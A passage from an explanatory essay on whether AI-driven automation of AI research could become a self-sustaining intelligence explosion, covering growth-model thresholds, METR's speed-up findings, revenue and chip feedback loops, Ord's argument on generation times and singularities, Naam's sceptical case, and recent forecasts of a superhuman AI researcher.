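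The direct route from A to its own growth has a strength of 1 − b, and the route through AI has a strength of m × u × v. Their total has to exceed 1, and subtracting 1 − b from both sides and dividing by b gives:

(m/b) × u × v > 1

The first term is r again. In the simpler model, every gain in efficiency became an equal gain in labour, so u × v was 1 and only r mattered.

Cunningham and colleagues quantify the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of model capability. Comparisons of models trained with different amounts of computing power suggest that each doubling of that power adds about 4.5 points. The team assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount. When r is 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep the growth rate steady, or rise by about 15 per cent per point.

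For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. On this calibration, Anthropic's research loop would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than 15 per cent.

The actual benefit seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they estimated in spring 2026, the gain is about 9 per cent per point. Over 14 points, roughly a year's progress at recent rates, 9 per cent per point compounds to a factor of 3.3, and 15 per cent to 7.1.

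The fourfold estimate is probably too high, and it covers people's own work rather than the whole of research, so 9 per cent is a generous average. But AI has recently become much more useful to researchers, so an average over 16 points may understate how much the latest few points added.

The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on r. Keeping the other assumptions and changing only the estimate of algorithmic progress gives:

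| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year (small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the calibration) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (whole process) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, even 9 per cent would be enough. This weakens the conclusion that the loop is currently below the threshold. However, a company that improved its whole process that quickly may also have increased its research effort more than threefold.

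### Why a doubled pace is not enough

For the AI research loop to sustain itself, the growth rate has to keep rising with staff and chips fixed, so the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic doesn't settle the question. If p is 0.8 and AI doubles the speed of research once and for all, the growth rate doubles immediately, then falls as ideas get harder to find. The growth rate is back to its original level by the time A has risen 32-fold.

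A fixed speed-up could still be dangerous. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve. Society would then have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

METR's figures imply that AI alone has made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. If growth in training compute produced half of the earlier progress and continued as before, algorithms must be improving about 2.4 times as fast. Over the same 16 points, research effort must then rise by 5 to 6 per cent a point if extra researchers never duplicate work, or by 11 per cent if m is 0.5. Both rough estimates are below the 15 per cent threshold, and Anthropic's newest models would lower them further because they score higher than Opus 4.8. The loop is therefore too weak unless r is well above 1.

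Davidson takes METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. He thinks better models have increased research labour much more than he expected. He argues that if AI did not cause most of the recent speed-up, each unit of research must be producing more progress than before, which would also strengthen the loop.

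That second argument depends on what caused the speed-up. If Anthropic benefited from reasoning training a year after OpenAI, as nostalgebraist suggests, it may have made a lot of progress with little extra effort. But it can make that discovery only once, so the speed-up would be weak evidence that research will be more productive in future.

### Narrow gains and temporary spurts

Even a self-sustaining loop might not improve AI at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI improve algorithms, from broad capability, which makes it useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capability has to feed back into research. AI could therefore improve faster and faster at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, while progress elsewhere stayed slow for lack of suitable data.

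Narrow progress could still lead to broad progress. For example, an AI that was only trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would be useful in almost every job.

Acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computation by 45 per cent, and even infinite efficiency would cut it by only 50 per cent. The loop may look powerful at first, but it stalls once the other process accounts for nearly all the computation. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses a chip at half its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

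METR found this sort of slowdown in an experiment on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. AI agents made cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human improvements cost more at the start, about $2,500 for each one per cent of extra speed, but the returns diminished much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take all the fruit within reach.

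### Revenue as a second loop

So far, the amount of computing power has been fixed. When Cunningham and colleagues let AI companies spend their revenue on chips and data, the condition becomes approximately:

r × u × v + y × (t + d) + r × v × y × s > 1

Here y is the percentage rise in revenue from a one per cent gain in capability. The letters t and d stand for the percentage gains in capability from one per cent more training compute and one per cent more data, and s is the share of research spending that goes to computing power. The three terms cover the research loop, the revenue that pays for bigger training runs, and the revenue that pays for more AI researchers and experiments. The condition assumes that companies add chips and data in proportion to their revenue.

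Cunningham and colleagues leave the full estimate to future work, but some of their figures allow a rough one. They calibrate the research loop at just under 0.6. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If better models caused all of that growth, spending on training chips would add about 0.5 to the total. With computing power at two-thirds of research spending, research chips would add another 0.3, for a total of about 1.4. If better models caused only half of the revenue growth, the total would be close to 1.

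On these numbers, AI development could accelerate by itself even though the research loop alone is too weak to make that happen. But the calculation assumes that chip prices don't rise as companies buy more, and much of the money that AI companies spend currently comes from investors rather than customers. The time it takes to build data centres also slows the loop, and local opposition can cause further delays. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local protests.

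AI that improved chips would strengthen this loop. Forethought argues that if better software is not enough, progress could still accelerate through chip technology and production. Returns to chip research have been high. The 18-fold rise in research behind Moore's law produced about 21 doublings, which puts r for chips at about 5, far above most estimates for AI software.

80,000 Hours describes two main views of what would happen if AI capabilities kept improving. Some expect software to drive an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months. Others, typically economists, expect chips and robots to matter more and the acceleration to take 5 to 20 years. 80,000 Hours finds the evidence for the chip loop stronger than the evidence for the software loop.

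### Why a minimum cycle time rules out a singularity

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, but a company has to finish building a model before that model can help with the next one. Ord therefore models the loop as a series of separate turns, each with its own generation time. He proves that capability reaches infinity at a definite date if and only if two things are true:

- The generation times of all the turns, however many there are, add up to a finite total.
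- The gains from all the turns add up to more than any finite amount.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only a finite number of turns can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability can't pass a fixed limit, however many turns there are. But if the generation times have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many turns happen before a definite date and together take capability past every finite level.

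A singularity requires the generation times to have a finite total, not just to approach zero. If they are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total is infinite, because the third and fourth terms add up to more than ½, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on. There is then no singularity, even if each turn multiplies capability by an enormous and rapidly growing factor. If the nth turn instead takes 1/n^1.01, only slightly less, the total is finite, at about 101 units of time. A gain of just 1/n per turn would then be enough for a singularity.

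A minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity. If every turn takes at least a week, there are at most 53 turns in any year, and an infinite number of turns would take infinite time.

Growth could still be faster than any exponential. Suppose capability starts at 1, and each turn of the loop takes a year and adds the square of the current level. Capability then rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five years. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year.

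Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Rewriting an agent's harness can take seconds, but developing better training methods takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. He suggests that growth might first speed up as AI replaces slower human work, then settle into a much faster exponential when the generation time stops falling, and finally level off. He also proposes that governments require companies to report their generation times.

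Measuring p over a short period cannot show whether growth is heading for a singularity. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on, growth would keep accelerating but capability would never become infinite. A loop with p above 1 today might also reach a limit next year, so Ord treats such measurements as useful but limited evidence.

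METR's time horizon would become infinite if an AI never failed at any task of the kind METR tests, but that AI would not necessarily be infinitely intelligent. It might still be worse than people at learning from a few examples, or slower than another AI at the same tasks.

### Naam's case for diminishing returns

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) presents the most detailed recent case against an intelligence explosion. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who correctly predicted the rapid fall in the price of solar power, expects AI to keep improving very fast compared with other technologies. But he calculates that the AI research loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

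Naam argues that companies have needed exponentially more resources to maintain the pace of progress, and that better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. He thinks real research is much harder than benchmark tasks, and that AI's impressive scores on those tasks often bring sharply diminishing returns. As of September 2026, he saw no sign of runaway acceleration.

The growth models already account for the exponentially increasing resources that AI progress has required. If ideas get harder to find, b is above zero, and growth can still accelerate when AI adds labour fast enough. Treating the extra resources as a separate objection would count the same difficulty twice. The objection about benchmarks is stronger, because the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmark scores, and a point on it may be worth less in real research than it seems.

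METR's report, published six weeks after Naam's essay, casts doubt on his claim about acceleration but is weaker evidence against his main conclusion. By the rough calculation above, METR's figures imply that if r is 1, the loop would have to be about 1.4 to 3 times stronger to sustain itself. That shortfall is much smaller than a factor of 5 to 10, but it doesn't disappear. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data is needed.

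The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published the essay, is agnostic about whether the explosion will happen and doubts that the answer matters much in practice. He expects AI in 2040 to look "godlike" with or without a sudden take-off. He may be right about the capabilities of 2040, but people could prepare much better if those capabilities arrived over fourteen years rather than within one.

Other sceptics reached similar conclusions earlier. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argued that philosophers who defended the hypothesis relied on growth assumptions with too little support. Those assumptions now have more evidence behind them, but the most important ones are still uncertain. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepted that coding assistants were making AI research much easier and expected at least a year of rapid progress, but did not think this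 would lead to a fast take-off.

### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project forecasts that the transition will come very soon. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In November 2026 the group moved its predicted dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

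They used several methods:

| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in Anthropic's share of automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the rising benefit of each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
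| The group's full model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic. METR's report was the group's largest reason for changing its forecast, and Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI has progressed 1.7 times as fast. If the true figure is much lower, or if late reasoning training caused most of the speedup, several of the dates would be later.

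The February date is the least reliable. Even under the most aggressive version of the group's model, the chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026 was less than 4 per cent. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's result, which makes sense if the model was basically right and events followed one of its less likely paths. But they also say that the model was wrong in some way they have not yet identified, and the remaining histories may share that fault. When they also required the speed-up in May 2026 to be 1.2-fold, the predicted date moved later.

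All the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, which Lifland and colleagues strongly recommend doing.

The group's forecasts have changed in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to 75 per cent in July. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change.

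METR's result surprised other forecasters as well. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In a 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028.

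The simple extrapolations mostly leave out the feedback loop, so they could be right about when AI will automate research even if r is below 1 and growth slows afterwards. What happens after automation depends much more on the loop. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, gives superintelligence within a year. A simple model by Davidson gives a similar date if software alone can sustain an explosion.
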